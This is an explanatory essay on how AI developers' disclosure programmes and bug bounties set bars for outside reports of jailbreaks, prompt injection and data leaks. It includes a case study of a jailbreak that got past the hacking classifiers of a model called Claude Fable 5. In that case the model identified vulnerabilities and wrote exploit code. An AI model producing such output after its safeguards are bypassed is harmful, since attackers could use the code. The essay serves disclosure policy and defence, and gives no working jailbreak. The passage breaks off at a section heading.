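# How low to set the bar for outside reports of AI safety and security issues

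## What is a reporting bar, and what are false alarms and missed issues?

AI companies test their models before release, but outsiders keep finding faults afterwards. One person may discover a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Another may notice that a service has shown one customer someone else's file. Developers such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI run disclosure programmes, which are published channels, with rules, for outsiders to report flaws. A programme that pays for the reports it accepts as valid is called a bug bounty.

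AI developers adopted the practice from software security, where reports usually concern vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. AI needs a broader term, and *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which surveys twelve reporting systems and proposes a shared one, uses "flaw". It defines a flaw as any conditions or behaviours that let someone or something violate a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects, whether or not the policy is written down. A flaw can exist without an attacker and before anyone has been hurt. For example, a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice to an ordinary user has a flaw, even though there is no security vulnerability to fix.

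A programme's reporting bar is how certain, well documented and serious a finding must be before the programme wants to receive it. A programme with a low bar wants suspicions as well as demonstrated problems. *Engaging with Security Researchers*, by Beardsley and Larson of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), argues for a low bar. It borrows the slogan "See Something, Say Something" from an American public-safety campaign that asks citizens to report suspicious activity and leave the assessment to the authorities.

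### One report, from discovery to fix

In an invented case, a researcher pastes a contract into a chatbot and asks for a summary. The reply ends with a few unrelated lines that give a stranger's name, a street address and the total of an unpaid invoice. She runs the same prompt forty more times in fresh sessions and gets an ordinary summary each time.

The service may have mixed up two customers' sessions and shown her someone else's data, which would be a serious fault. The model may also have made the person up, as language models do, or repeated text memorised in training, which would be a different sort of privacy flaw. She can't tell which of these happened from what she sees on her screen.

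*Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, from CERT/CC, the coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, divides the life of a report into discovery, reporting, validation and prioritisation, remediation, public awareness, and deployment of the fix. The scheme does not name the step between discovery and reporting, when the finder decides whether to send a report, and many findings go no further than this. CISA's *Binding Operational Directive 20-01* (2020), which ordered US federal agencies to set up disclosure programmes, lists reasons people give up: they cannot tell where to send a report, reporting looks like too much work, or they fear legal action. For AI, Longpre and Appel add in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that researchers often do not know what to report, when, or to whom.

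She has some reason to fear legal trouble, since she may have a stranger's private data on her screen. Programmes address this with a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal or account action against researchers who follow the rules. Anthropic's bounty policy of May 2026 forbids researchers to access other people's data but makes an exception for inadvertent access, which they must report. However, a programme can give a researcher full legal protection and still not want her report. HackerOne, a company that hosts disclosure programmes for others, now offers its clients a safe harbour written for AI research, which covers tests of things like unintended outputs, but it notes that adopting the safe harbour does not change a programme's scope.

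Suppose she sends it. Her report first goes to triage, where someone decides whether it is real, how serious it is and who should act. On Intigriti, another hosting platform, the triage team tries to reproduce the problem and checks that it fits the programme's scope, then either forwards the report or closes it. Our triager runs the prompt and gets an ordinary summary. This shows very little, judging by Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, which says the company's staff cannot know in such cases whether they are doing something wrong, the report is mistaken, or the behaviour turns up once in a hundred tries.

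The triager can ask the reporter for more information, but the reporter has none to give, so her honest report could end under either of two labels. According to HackerOne's *Report States*, a report that waits more than thirty days for more information closes automatically as "informative", without lowering the reporter's reputation on the platform. If the triager instead chooses "not applicable", the label for a report without a valid reproducible issue, the reporter loses five reputation points, compared with the seven she would earn for a resolved report.

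The triager may instead pass the report to engineers who can read the server logs. The exact time of her session helps them more than her forty failed attempts to reproduce the problem. They may find that the server mixed up two sessions at that minute, fix the fault, ask her to check the fix and agree with her on a date for publishing. Or they may find that no customer's session contained such an invoice, and close the report.

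### The four outcomes

The outcome of a report depends on whether the issue is real and whether the developer acts on it. Acting on a report means finding and fixing the fault if the issue is real, or investigating until the developer establishes that there is nothing to fix.

| | The developer acts | The developer does not act |
|---|---|---|
| **The issue is real** (two sessions crossed) | Caught issue: engineers find the fault and fix it | **Missed issue**: she never reports it, the programme turns her away, or a triager wrongly closes the report |
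| **The issue is not real** (the model invented the stranger) | **False alarm**: staff spend time looking for a leak that never happened | Nothing lost: she keeps it to herself and no one spends time on it |

There are two kinds of error. A false alarm is a report that turns out, when checked, to describe no real issue. A missed issue is a real issue that nobody reported, or that the programme turned away or wrongly closed. Calling a report a false alarm doesn't imply that the reporter did anything wrong. The researcher in the example would have acted well even if the stranger turned out to be fictional.

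The table sorts cases by what was actually true, which a programme's own records often don't show. A triager who closes a report after failing to reproduce the issue knows only that the attempt failed, and may never find out which row the case belonged in. Missed issues are even harder to see, because many leave no record. CISA's 2020 directive requires agencies to submit ten figures about their programmes, including the number of reports, the number found valid and the median time to a first response, but all ten are based on reports the agencies received.

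The second of those figures, the validity rate, can understate the share of submitted reports that describe real issues. CISA's example of a valid report is one that is in scope and not a false positive, so a real problem in a system outside the programme's scope would count as invalid. The rate is therefore too low in any programme that counts this way and has a narrow scope.

A bar cannot let in only the real issues, because when the researcher is deciding whether to write, neither she nor the developer knows whether her sighting is real. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hundred researchers a year have a sighting like hers, and three of the hundred are real. A programme that requires a repeatable demonstration receives none of these reports, so it has no false alarms and three missed issues. A programme that asks for all hundred gets ninety-seven false alarms and a chance, but no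 guarantee, of catching the three real issues. Its validity rate on these cases is 3 per cent, which makes it look worse run than the first programme. Whether the ninety-seven fruitless checks are worthwhile depends on how much work each check takes and how much harm a leak would do.

### What the bar is made of

"The bar" sounds like a single height, but a programme sets several requirements, and it can set each of them separately.

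Scope is the range of products and kinds of flaw that a programme covers. The researcher with the invoice can't tell whether her report is in scope for Anthropic's security bounty, because she doesn't know whether the chatbot leaked a customer's data or made the customer up. The bounty is directed at infrastructure and code and excludes hallucinations, so her report may well belong there if it describes a leak, but not if the customer was invented. Longpre and colleagues put every kind of flaw in scope for their own reporting system, arguing that breadth "reduces false negatives at intake" (a false negative is a missed issue). They accept that the form must then do more to sort reports, for example with a question about whether harm has already happened.

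When people call a bar high or low, they usually mean how strong the evidence must be. The common standard in security is a proof of concept, a working demonstration that someone can trigger the flaw. For one class of attack on its AI agents, OpenAI (2026) requires the behaviour to reproduce at least half the time. A report of a behaviour that occurred once in forty-one attempts would fail that test, but it would meet Longpre and Appel's recommendation that reports about a model's outputs state how often the bad output appears. CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), a joint guide with American, Japanese, Dutch and British partner agencies, advises programmes to publish both a minimum and an ideal. A summary of the vulnerability can be enough for the minimum, while the ideal report adds a pared-down proof of concept, a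 write-up and an assessment of impact.

Developers also grade confirmed flaws by severity, meaning how much harm they could cause, and the grade can depend on circumstances that an outsider cannot see. In Microsoft's severity ratings for AI systems, the theft of a model counts as critical if its design or weights (the learned numbers that make it work) are confidential, and as low if they are public. The researcher who sees one stranger's invoice has a similar problem. The leak is small, but the fault behind it might expose every customer, and she cannot tell whether it does without knowing the cause. A programme that demands a convincing account of serious harm at the outset is therefore, in practice, also demanding more evidence.

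The people running a programme also decide who may submit. CISA forbids federal agencies to limit testing to vetted researchers or US citizens, and requires them to accept anonymous reports. Anthropic's jailbreak programme was much more restrictive in August 2024. It was invitation-only and accepted only repeatable, universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of harmful request, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024). That is a high bar on nearly every count, which may suit a programme meant to stress-test one particular safeguard.

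The last factor is the form itself. In the twelve systems that Longpre and colleagues compared, the number of compulsory fields ranges from four on OpenAI's form at the bounty platform Bugcrowd to between eighteen and twenty on CISA's form for security incidents. More fields speed up triage but make people less likely to submit. Longpre and colleagues also found that even long forms can leave out important information. Developers need to know the model's version and the product through which the reporter reached it, but most forms have a set field only for the model's name.

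A programme can be strict on one of these requirements and lenient on another. CISA opens federal programmes to anyone but has the longest compulsory form in that survey, though for incidents rather than vulnerabilities. Another programme might ask for three sentences and a timestamp but accept them only from researchers it has approved. So a claim that a developer "has a low bar" is incomplete unless the speaker names the requirement.

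### Receiving a report, paying for it and acting on it

A programme sets separate bars for which reports it wants to receive, which it pays for, and which lead it to change something. The reporting bar is the first of these, and a programme can set it low without lowering the other two.

Existing programmes already separate them. Microsoft says it is happy to receive and review every submission to its AI bounty, but warns that some kinds will earn no award. Google excludes jailbreaks from its AI bounty but still encourages researchers to report them, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Under GitLab's *HackerOne Process*, the software company's handbook for its triagers, an out-of-scope report earns no bounty, but staff may still open a work item if there is something to fix.

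Microsoft may pay for a report of a Windows vulnerability without promptly fixing it. It considers whether the vulnerability violates the intent of a security boundary or security feature, and whether it is severe enough to meet the "bar for servicing." If either answer is no, Microsoft's default is to consider the problem for the next version of Windows and issue no update now. Yet it also runs bounties on many of the secondary protections that it does not patch by default.

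A developer that examines a flaw properly and decides to leave it in place has not missed it. HackerOne notes that programmes often close a report as "informative" to signal that they have accepted the risk. The developer may have judged the severity poorly, but it did so knowing the facts.

A programme can confuse researchers when it states its bars together without saying what each one is for. In its bounty policy, Anthropic promises to promptly evaluate "any potential vulnerability" that a researcher reports, tells researchers that they must provide a working proof of concept, and says it won't pay for a report with too little detail to reproduce. The first statement seems to be about which reports Anthropic will accept, the second could be about acceptance or payment, and the third is about payment. Someone who saw a problem once and couldn't reproduce it could read the policy carefully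 and still not know whether Anthropic wants her report, although the clause on inadvertently accessed data suggests that it does.

With separate bars, the programme could give her a clear answer in advance: it wants her three sentences and the time of her session, it will pay only if its engineers confirm a leak, and it won't change the product because of one sighting. She could then write the report in five minutes, expecting no money, and an engineer could look up the session in the logs.

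## What do AI developers ask outside researchers to report?

AI developers mostly ask researchers to report security holes in their products, with steps for reproducing them. They usually handle misbehaviour by the model itself separately, and direct jailbreak reports to a mailbox, a feedback button or a bounty that researchers must apply to join. No developer plainly asks researchers to report a problem they are unsure about in the rules compared below, although a few phrases come close.

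Developers revise these rules often. On 7 May 2026, Anthropic closed an unpaid programme for security flaws and moved the programme's reports to its paid security bounty (Anthropic, 2026). Researchers can report jailbreaks by applying to join the bounty described in Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) or by writing to the mailbox listed in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025). Anthropic also opened a programme for hacking-related jailbreaks in 2026, when it returned its model Claude Fable 5 to service. OpenAI launched a safety bounty on 25 March 2026 alongside its older security bounty. Google used to take AI reports through its programme for product abuse (*VRP 2025 Year in Review*), but announced a dedicated AI bounty on 6 October 2025 in *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025). Thinking Machines Lab, a smaller developer, has an undated *Coordinated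 Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* that was online in July 2026.

| Channel and date of its rules | What the developer wants | Evidence | Who may submit, and pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: security bounty (7 May 2026) | Flaws in infrastructure and code | A working proof of concept | The public; paid |
| Anthropic: universal jailbreak bounty (16 March 2026) | Universal jailbreaks that reveal details about biological threats | Answers to harmful questions that Anthropic supplies | Accepted applicants; up to $35,000 |
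| Anthropic: cyber jailbreak programme (2026) | Potential jailbreaks of Fable 5 for hacking | No threshold in the announcement | The public; unpaid |
| Anthropic: safety mailbox (14 February 2025) | Safety issues and jailbreaks of any kind | Enough detail to replicate the issue | The public; no reward offered |
| OpenAI: safety bounty (25 March 2026) | Hijacked or harmful agents, leaks of proprietary information, evasion of account controls | Depends on the kind of flaw | The public, by application; paid |
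| SecurityWeek on Google's AI bounty (October 2025) | Attacks that harm a victim's account or data, or steal a model | Depends on the kind of attack | The public; base rewards up to $20,000 |
| Thinking Machines Lab: security policy (online July 2026) | Technical flaws in systems and services | Step-by-step reproduction | The public; unpaid |

Meta and xAI (since renamed SpaceXAI) limit their programmes to conventional security problems, such as stolen company data or access to other people's accounts. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) says that both exclude jailbreaks. xAI directs reports about its models to a safety mailbox. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Woods and Li, 2025) quotes Meta as excluding some AI flaws partly because they "cannot consistently be reproduced". Such a rule could exclude the researcher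 with the stranger's invoice, who saw the problem once in forty-one attempts.

Google defines most of the issues it wants reported by the damage to a victim. Its AI bounty covers attacks that change someone's account or data, leak sensitive information without the user's approval, extract a model's parameters or persistently disable a service. But SecurityWeek reports that it excludes prompt injections, in which an attacker plants instructions in a web page, an email or other text the model will read. The most likely explanation is that Google pays for a changed account however the attacker managed it, but not for showing only that a model follows planted instructions. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* explains that multipliers can raise the top payment from $20,000 to $30,000.

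Confidentiality depends more on the kind of flaw than on the company. Someone who finds a security hole can expect to publish it eventually. Anthropic and Thinking Machines Lab ask for silence until they have agreed the timing, while Google asks only for reasonable notice and says "we buy bugs, not silence". Under Google's *Expanding Transparency*, the company will itself publish reports that are submitted from 1 December 2026 and earn $10,000 or more in its main bounty. It will do so at least thirty days after the fix, and researchers can stay anonymous. By contrast, anyone who joins Anthropic's universal jailbreak bounty signs a non-disclosure agreement that covers even jailbreaks the company has already dealt with. OpenAI imposes similar terms in its bounty for biological and other weapons risks, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who think such agreements deter some researchers.

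### Different bars inside one company

Anthropic sets its highest bar for reports in its universal jailbreak bounty. Accepted researchers get free access to a model with the company's current safeguards and a list of harmful biological questions. They earn money by finding a single technique that draws detailed and accurate answers across the list, which Anthropic grades against an internal rubric. A technique that only partly works is unlikely to qualify, and a suspicion without a working technique does not. Anthropic also wants the bounty to be a central channel for reporting jailbreaks that are already circulating in public. The application requirement fits poorly with that aim, because anyone might come across such a jailbreak.

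The cyber programme is much more open. Anthropic invites researchers to submit "potential cyber jailbreaks" and has drafted a scale for grading their severity. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that anyone can take part without a non-disclosure agreement, publish after coordinating the timing with Anthropic, and share the same jailbreak with other affected developers.

They attribute the contrast with the biology bounty to outside pressure. The US government reportedly got access to Fable 5 suspended within days of its launch because of the model's hacking abilities, which gave Anthropic a strong reason to show it had a credible process. The explanation is plausible but rests largely on the timing. Anthropic also has more to keep secret in the biology bounty, because it gives participants its test questions, but that doesn't explain why a jailbreak must stay secret after Anthropic has fixed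 it.

Anthropic's safety mailbox has the widest scope but comes with the fewest promises. Anthropic promises to acknowledge security reports within three business days and offers a safe harbour to people who follow its security policy. But the policy excludes adversarial testing of its models, so it is unclear whether either promise covers someone who reports a jailbreak. It is also unclear where to send such a report. The website policy and a July list of reporting channels (Anthropic, 2026) give a user-safety mailbox, while the security bounty's rules direct jailbreaks to a different one. Someone with a doubtful finding about biological weapons can only email one of these addresses, even though Anthropic has a programme with its own terms for equally doubtful findings about hacking.

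OpenAI divides its bounties differently. Its security bounty covers "vulnerabilities, bugs, or security flaws", and its safety bounty covers problems that could cause real harm but aren't security vulnerabilities. Staff may move a report between the two, so the researcher with the invoice could report what she saw before knowing whether it was a leak. At Anthropic she would have to guess which channel to use.

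In its safety bounty, OpenAI asks for different evidence depending on what went wrong. Prompt injections that hijack an agent, an AI system that takes actions for its user, must work at least half the time. For other harmful actions by an agent, OpenAI asks that the report indicate "plausible and material harm" and sets no success rate. Read literally, these rules could allow a report of an agent that once deleted a customer's files unprompted, but not a report of a hijacking that worked one time in three.

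OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from its safety bounty, and gives the example of one that only gets a model to use rude language. It accepts reports of more serious jailbreaks through private campaigns, such as those on biological risk. It will also consider rewarding reports of flaws outside its list if the flaws open a direct path to harming users and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". A researcher who has seen only a symptom of a flaw would struggle to meet the last condition.

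### Wording that seems to invite doubtful reports

Anthropic's wording comes closest to inviting reports of something less than a vulnerability. Its website policy and its security bounty rules both describe acceptable testing as a search for a potential vulnerability "or any associated indicator of a vulnerability", which would seem to include a single strange reply. The phrase is in a list of conditions under which Anthropic will presume that a researcher acted in good faith. It helps to protect someone who looks for indicators and reports them, but it isn't a request for every indicator.

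However, Anthropic demands a working proof of concept. In its security bounty, this might only be a condition for payment, but Anthropic made the same demand in the unpaid programme that it closed in May 2026. There, it also listed the demand among the conditions for presuming good faith, which it does not do in the bounty. So Anthropic seems to require a proof of concept to accept a report, at least on paper. It also reserves the right to close false or theoretical reports as "not applicable" if an automated scanner produced them or an AI wrote them.

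The company's website uses less strict wording, though it links to the same submission form. There, the company asks researchers to be prepared to give, "at a minimum", the flaw's type and severity, technical details, steps to reproduce it, and scripts, screenshots or recordings. Someone who has seen the flaw only once may have just a screenshot. Even so, the company's minimum is closer to CISA's ideal report than to CISA's minimum.

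Anthropic's July 2026 list has the loosest wording. It mentions open communication with the research community that allows "informal reporting of potential issues or concerns", but it gives no address for such reports, so the offer is most useful to people who already know someone at the company. Barton-Cooper and Gleave had to approach personal contacts at developers to get attention for their findings, and most researchers have no such contacts.

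Thinking Machines Lab gives the clearest instruction for a case like the invoice. A researcher who encounters personal data must stop at once, save none of it and report it. Under that rule, she would have reported the invoice before making her forty further attempts, when she knew even less about what she had seen. But the company also asks for step-by-step reproduction instructions and directs model safety concerns to a separate address. She could reasonably conclude that she had to report the invoice but couldn't write a report the company would accept.

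### How common these exclusions are

Piao and colleagues examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI companies, in a study they updated in January 2026. They drew the companies from the market research firm Gartner's product lists for nine AI categories. They looked for each company's policy in a database of security contact files, on the major bounty platforms, through web searches and on the company's own website.

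Ninety-six companies, or 36 per cent, had no apparent reporting channel, though some channels may have been missed. About 40 per cent of the companies ran bounties, and 16 per cent had disclosure programmes that paid nothing. Another 21 companies offered only a contact address or similar channel. Among companies that build models, only 8 per cent lacked a channel.

Only 48 of the 264 companies mentioned AI flaws in their policies. The researchers split the relevant passages into 422 units. After two researchers independently coded the same 100 units and largely agreed, the team sorted all 422 by theme and counted how often companies put each kind of flaw in or out of scope.

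| Kind of flaw | Policies that name it | Policies that put it in scope |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 9 |
| Model extraction (copying or stealing a model) | 10 | 9 |
| Prompt injection | 14 | 10 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 22 | 10 |
| Jailbreaks | 11 | 3 |
| Hallucination | 7 | 1 |

The share for jailbreaks is 27 per cent of the policies that name them, but only about 1 per cent of all companies in the sample. For prompt injection, the figures are 71 per cent and about 4 per cent. For harmful output, they are 45 per cent and about 4 per cent, although the paper also gives the 45 per cent figure as 42 per cent in one place.

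These percentages don't measure how many companies would accept such a report. Piao and colleagues count 115 companies that have a channel but do not address AI flaws in their policies, and some of them fix such flaws anyway. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, has patched a prompt injection flaw even though its policy does not mention AI. A company that doesn't want jailbreak reports also has more reason to mention them in its policy than a company that would accept them under its general rules. The figure of three in eleven may therefore understate how willing companies are to accept these reports.

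The invoice report could belong at either end of the table, depending on whether it shows a leak or an invented customer. All nine policies that name data access would cover a leak, but only one of the seven that name hallucination would cover an invented customer. Piao and colleagues find that companies are most willing to accept AI flaws when they describe them by the security goal violated. That helps a researcher who knows the cause much more than one who has seen only the output.

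Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with 320 incidents, up to December 2024, from a public database of AI failures. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41 per cent of the incidents, but only 5 per cent of companies put such problems in scope. The database depends heavily on press coverage, so it probably overstates the share of newsworthy failures. The researchers recommend that companies at least track these problems through dedicated safety reporting, but don't argue that companies should widen their scope.

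Their record of policy changes ends in August 2025, before Google's AI bounty, OpenAI's safety bounty and Anthropic's cyber programme began. The largest developers have since added more ways to report AI flaws, although Google and OpenAI still exclude general jailbreaks from their public bounties.

### The dispute over jailbreaks

Google gave three reasons in 2024 for leaving jailbreaks out of its bounty. A jailbreak usually affects only the user's own session, which makes its impact hard to assess. Google pays the first person to report a flaw, but it is hard to tell whether two jailbreaks are the same. There may also be infinitely many jailbreaks for any model, so fully preventing them may be infeasible. When it launched the AI bounty in 2025, Google added that a reward programme was the wrong format for problems with a model's content, and pointed people to the feedback functions inside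 its products.

Barton-Cooper, who manages research at the AI safety training programme MATS, and Gleave, who heads the testing organisation FAR.AI, dispute Google's claim that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term effort across many disciplines. Both have reported jailbreaks to developers, so they have first-hand experience of the existing channels, but they also have an interest in better ones. They argue that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. If so, one report could help developers block much more than one prompt. Not every jailbreak necessarily belongs to a class that developers can block, but a report can be useful even if developers cannot prevent them all.

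Google's point about the user's own session works well for trivial, harmless jailbreaks, such as tricking a chatbot into swearing at the user, but badly for jailbreaks that produce weapons instructions, because the potential victims are outside the conversation. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking to help with explosives and attack planning. OpenAI and Anthropic already treat the dangerous cases differently by offering special bounties for biological risks.

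Duplicates are harder to dismiss. Google now receives fifteen times as many duplicate reports across its main bounty as it did in 2023, and sorting jailbreaks would add to that work. Markovic (2026) reports in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* that the company has stopped accepting product vulnerability reports in a separate programme after a surge of invalid AI-written submissions. But who reported a jailbreak first matters mainly when money depends on it, and Anthropic's cyber programme avoids that question by not paying for reports.

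Barton-Cooper and Gleave also tried the feedback functions that Google recommends. They could mark a response as unsafe, but they got no acknowledgement and could not track whether anyone acted. A separate form for legal complaints carried a warning that submitting it did not guarantee action. Both options let them complain about a particular response but not explain the jailbreak method, which an engineer would need to block similar attempts.

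An email address for safety reports sets almost no formal bar, but a serious issue can still be missed if nobody reads the reports. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI's safety address about a universal jailbreak and attached screenshots that included redacted evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. This is one case, and xAI may have acted without telling him, but he had no way of knowing.

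Anthropic lists a mailbox for jailbreaks of any kind, so the two researchers go too far when they write that someone outside the bounty programs has nowhere to safely disclose a jailbreak involving weapons of mass destruction. They are more convincing when they argue that researchers need a year-round channel with published criteria and some assurance of a response. They also want developers to pay for these reports. Google mostly objects to paying, and its objections would not prevent it from opening an unpaid channel where researchers could describe a jailbreak and get a reply.

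## Why are AI safety findings often uncertain when they are reported?

A researcher who comes across an AI flaw usually has a prompt, a reply and perhaps a screenshot. She can't tell from these how often the behaviour would recur, whether the developer intended it or has since changed the system, or whether the reply would help anyone do harm. Trying the prompt again only helps her estimate how often the behaviour would recur, and it helps less than she might expect.

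### Output that varies between attempts

Conventional software follows fixed instructions, whereas AI systems "operate on probabilistic rules learned from vast quantities of data", as Piao and colleagues write. A language model usually picks each word partly at random from several likely ones, so the same prompt can produce a refusal once and a harmful answer the next time. Kumari, in *Explained*, cites Microsoft's warning that a prompt that fails to get past a safeguard may give a different result when repeated.

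If a flaw appears in 5 per cent of attempts, someone who makes ten attempts has only about a 40 per cent chance of seeing it, because the chance of seeing nothing in all ten is 0.95^10, or about 0.60. In general, the chance of seeing a flaw at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is the flaw's rate and n is the number of attempts.

| How often the flaw appears | Chance of seeing it in 10 attempts | Chance of seeing it in 40 attempts | Attempts needed for a 95% chance |
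|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | over 99.9% | 5 |
| 20% | 89% | over 99.9% | 14 |
| 5% | 40% | 87% | 59 |
| 1% | 10% | 33% | 299 |

If a triager tries each report ten times and closes it when nothing happens, they will wrongly close about 60 per cent of reports of real flaws that appear in 5 per cent of attempts. Ten attempts would be plenty for agent hijacks in OpenAI's safety bounty, which must make the agent misbehave at least half the time to qualify. But a programme that uses ten attempts for every report will reject most of the rarer flaws, even if its rules set no minimum rate.

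The researcher who saw a stranger's invoice made forty further attempts and got forty ordinary summaries. She would have had a 13 per cent chance of that result if the fault appeared 5 per cent of the time, and a 67 per cent chance if it appeared 1 per cent of the time. So her attempts make a common fault unlikely but do little to rule out a rare one. She might report a rate of one in forty-one, but that figure is probably too high because it includes the sighting that prompted her to start counting.

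The formula also assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and that the attempts don't affect one another. That is reasonable for random variation in a model's wording, but not for a server that mixes up two customers' sessions when it is busy. A triager could make all fifty-nine attempts while the server is quiet, see nothing, and wrongly dismiss the report.

Published failure rates don't show how often a particular attack will work either. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, gives the chance that a single attempt will break a model's safeguards. In November 2026, the figures for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon were 5.7 per cent for chemical misuse and 6.2 per cent for biological misuse. Though close to the 5 per cent in the example, these figures are averages over many attacks. The same averages could come from a few attacks that nearly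 always work and many that never do, however often they are repeated. The chance of success also depends on the effort behind an attack, as iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that these safeguards weaken under sustained pressure.

### The Claude Fable 5 report

The other three doubts all came up in June 2026, when a report of one jailbreak led to the suspension of two AI models. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. It shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to a few trusted partners for defensive security work. Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests for help with hacking.

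Researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, found a way past those safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model then identified a number of software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon reportedly told Anthropic first, according to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*. On the evening of Thursday 11 June, it also called US officials. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). It is unclear whether Amazon ran its tests on its own initiative or because the government had asked for feedback.

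Accounts of the next day conflict. An official told Axios the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company ninety minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", and offered no details. IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* quotes the White House adviser David Sacks, who wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "refused" when the administration asked him to fix the jailbreak or remove the model.

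Anthropic received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both models. It could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no specifics. It had seen a demonstration, which it said turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak.

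Officials also suspected that a group linked to China had already used the same method, according to a report by the news site Semafor cited in Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic's AI model*. The basis for the suspicion is unclear. Anthropic disputed the claim and said the White House had never raised it with the company.

Over the following two weeks, Anthropic studied the report with the government and Amazon, and tested other models on the same tasks. It found that many less capable models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could produce the one demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The government lifted the controls on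 30 June and Anthropic restored access the next day.

### How far others support Anthropic's assessment

Anthropic made the comparison with weaker models itself, and it had an obvious interest in showing that the finding was minor. Press accounts such as The Decoder's attribute the result to Anthropic and include no new tests.

The best outside opinion comes from Katie Moussouris, who co-wrote the international standards for vulnerability disclosure and runs the company Luta Security. Anthropic sent her the report for her opinion. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read it. She concluded that the model had done ordinary defensive work and that the export controls were misguided. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic is not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026).

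Her judgement carries weight, but Anthropic chose her as a reader, and she does not describe running the comparison herself. She also did not claim that the safeguards had held up well. Fortune (2026) reports that she found the jailbreak easy but thought the model's value to defenders outweighed the risk of attackers using the technique. Other security professionals signed an open letter against the controls, but Moussouris acknowledged that they had not read the report. Their letter shows how much they value the model but is not evidence about the finding.

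Two other pieces of evidence concern the safeguards in general. Anthropic says that researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong, but this is Anthropic's account of their view. In late July, Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, published an independent comparison of four models, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It reported that the safeguards of Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of the other two each broke for under $300. FAR.AI did not test the Amazon finding.

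The choice of test code also limits what the comparison can show. According to Moussouris, the Amazon researchers used open-source code with known vulnerabilities and new code in which they had planted some. If weaker models can find all of these, the test was too easy to reveal whatever Fable 5 can do that weaker models can't. Anthropic's results are therefore good evidence that the output in the report added little, but weaker evidence that the same technique would have failed on harder targets. Finding out would require trying it on harder targets, and an outsider who did so would be producing the dangerous material that the safeguards are supposed to prevent.

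### Changed systems and unpublished intentions

Anyone who checked the Amazon finding in July would have been testing a different system from the one the researchers used. The model was still called Fable 5, but the new classifier blocked the technique almost every time. When the classifier blocks a request, Anthropic notifies the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8, so a tester who missed the notice could also mistake Opus 4.8's answer for Fable 5's. A failed attempt in July would have shown that the fix worked but couldn't have shown whether the June report was accurate.

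In that case everyone involved knew about the change. A researcher who reports an odd reply a week after seeing it usually cannot find out whether the developer has retrained a classifier since, and cannot go back to the old version to check. The developer may be able to check the old version if she reports exactly when the reply appeared.

The person reporting an issue may also not know what the developer was trying to prevent. After restoring Fable 5, Anthropic published an unusually detailed account of what its hacking classifiers are meant to block. They should block requests that mainly serve attackers, such as writing ransomware. Until Anthropic can better tell who is asking, they should also block legitimate but dangerous security work, such as developing exploits. Anthropic is generally willing to allow work that tends more towards defence, though it still blocks a large fraction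 of those requests. The classifiers are not meant to block routine work such as debugging.

Anthropic deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless because it hopes to miss fewer harmful ones. It calls this overblocking a "safety margin" and made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A researcher can therefore get past a real safeguard without reaching anything Anthropic considers dangerous. Anthropic classifies the Amazon finding as this kind of jailbreak. Such a jailbreak would look much like a serious one to the person who found it, because in both cases the model first refused and then complied.

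The published account doesn't remove all doubt. Anthropic wants to block the model from finding a vulnerability only if other widely available models would miss it, and a researcher can't tell from the reply alone whether they would. Anthropic also warns that it may change the classifiers in response to feedback. Some behaviour that looks like an obvious leak is not a fault by Anthropic's standards. For example, it does not try to stop people from extracting Claude's system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation, because it publishes them anyway. Researchers have less guidance elsewhere, because most of the policies that Piao and colleagues studied do not mention AI flaws.

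### Grading what a jailbreak adds

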